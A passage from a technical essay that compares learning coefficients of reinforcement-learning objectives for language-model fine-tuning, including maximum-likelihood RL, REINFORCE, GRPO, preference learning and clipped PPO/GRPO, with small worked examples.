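Actual training does neither. The optimizer draws new responses from the current policy at each step, so the data depend on the path of training and there is no single empirical loss L_n. The equality of forward and reverse λ describes the population objective, but nobody has used it to derive the distribution of policies trained this way.

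### Reinforcement learning read as maximum likelihood

Several recent papers describe reinforcement learning as maximum likelihood. Let p_w(x) be the probability that the policy π_w answers prompt x correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) shows that the gradient of log p_w(x) is the average gradient of log π_w over correct responses. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) treats each update as a likelihood step towards the current policy's correct responses and holds that target fixed during the update.

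The fixed-target loss and −log p_w(x) have the same gradient at the current policy, but their learning coefficients λ can differ. Suppose there are three possible responses, one of them wrong, with a uniform prior over their probabilities. The fixed-target loss has λ = 3/2 if the target gives both correct responses positive probability. The loss −log p_w(x) has λ = 1, because it does not depend on how probability is divided between the two correct responses.

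Tajwar and colleagues call p_w(x) an implicit likelihood. Davis and Recht (2025) object in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that maximizing log p_w(x) cannot naturally be interpreted as maximum likelihood unless there is exactly one correct answer. The loss passes the normalization test if the outcome is "correct" or "incorrect", but the outcome is set to "correct" for every prompt, so it is not data about how often people or models succeed.

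Davis and Recht show that several algorithms each maximize the average of an increasing function of p_w(x). For REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, the function is p itself. For fine-tuning on correct responses from the current policy, it is close to log p. For Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses, it is close to 2 arcsin √p. They see no reason to prefer another function to p, since a sufficiently flexible policy reaches p = 1 under all of them.

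The optimal policies are the same, but the volumes of nearly optimal policies differ. In the table, q is the probability of the wrong response among the three.

| Objective | K near the optimum | λ under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of fixed correct responses | q plus a squared error in the ratio of the other two | 3/2 |
| Log of the success probability | q | 1 |
| GRPO, idealized | 2√q | 2 |
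| Log odds of success | No finite optimum | None |
| KL-regularized reward | Quadratic | 1 |

The value for GRPO assumes infinitely large groups. With M responses per group and a negligible stabilizing constant, Davis and Recht's formula gives K ≈ √(M − 1)·q near q = 0, so the limiting λ is 1. The larger exponent appears only while q is well above 1/M.

Tajwar and colleagues found that the choice of function also affects optimization. Their method averages the gradient over the correct responses in a group, so it approaches the log objective as groups grow. In a maze task, it did better with 4 responses per prompt than a REINFORCE variant did with 128. Song and colleagues explain the effect of group size by the weight each prompt receives. A prompt with a success rate of 1% has weight 0.01 under REINFORCE, 0.15 under the averaging method with groups of 16, and 1 under the log objective.

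*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares fitting a policy directly to preference labels with fitting a reward model first and then optimizing a policy against it. The paper proves that both return the same policy if the reward models and the policies can represent the same reward functions and the optimization is exact. The result with a reference policy also assumes that the model contains the best unrestricted policies.

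The theorem is about optimal policies, and the learning coefficients of the two objectives can still differ. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, ten of which appear in preference pairs, λ is 4.5 for the label loss and 499.5 for the KL-regularized objective, because the latter depends on the probability of every response.

In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on summarization, training on new responses scored by a reward model did better than training directly on the labels, even with the same data, starting model and optimizer. They found most support for the explanation that a good reward model is simpler to learn than a good policy.

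### Clipped objectives

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and GRPO limit how much the objective can increase when the policy moves away from π_old, the policy that generated the responses. For a response with advantage A, they maximize the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A, where ρ = π_w/π_old and clip(ρ) is the value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε nearest to ρ. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives the standard form of GRPO, in which A is the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

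The loss changes during training because developers regularly replace π_old with the current policy. Responses in the same group are not independent samples, since they share a mean and a standard deviation. One can treat each prompt's whole group as one sample, but then n is the number of prompts. Clipping also makes the loss non-analytic and can leave it flat over a region of positive volume.

For example, let π_old = (¼, ¼, ½), with the first two responses correct and ε = 0.2. In a large group, the advantages are 1, 1 and −1. The clipped objective is at its maximum whenever π₁ and π₂ are both at least 0.3, which implies that π₃ is at most 0.4. Under a uniform prior, 16% of all policies meet this condition, so λ = 0. These policies all have the same loss, though their error rates range from 0% to 40%.

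GRPO's KL penalty removes the flat region. If π_ref = π_old and τ is below about 4.9, the only optimum is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the point of the flat region closest to the reference policy. K rises linearly in every direction from this point, so λ = 2. Without clipping, the KL-regularized objective has λ = 1.
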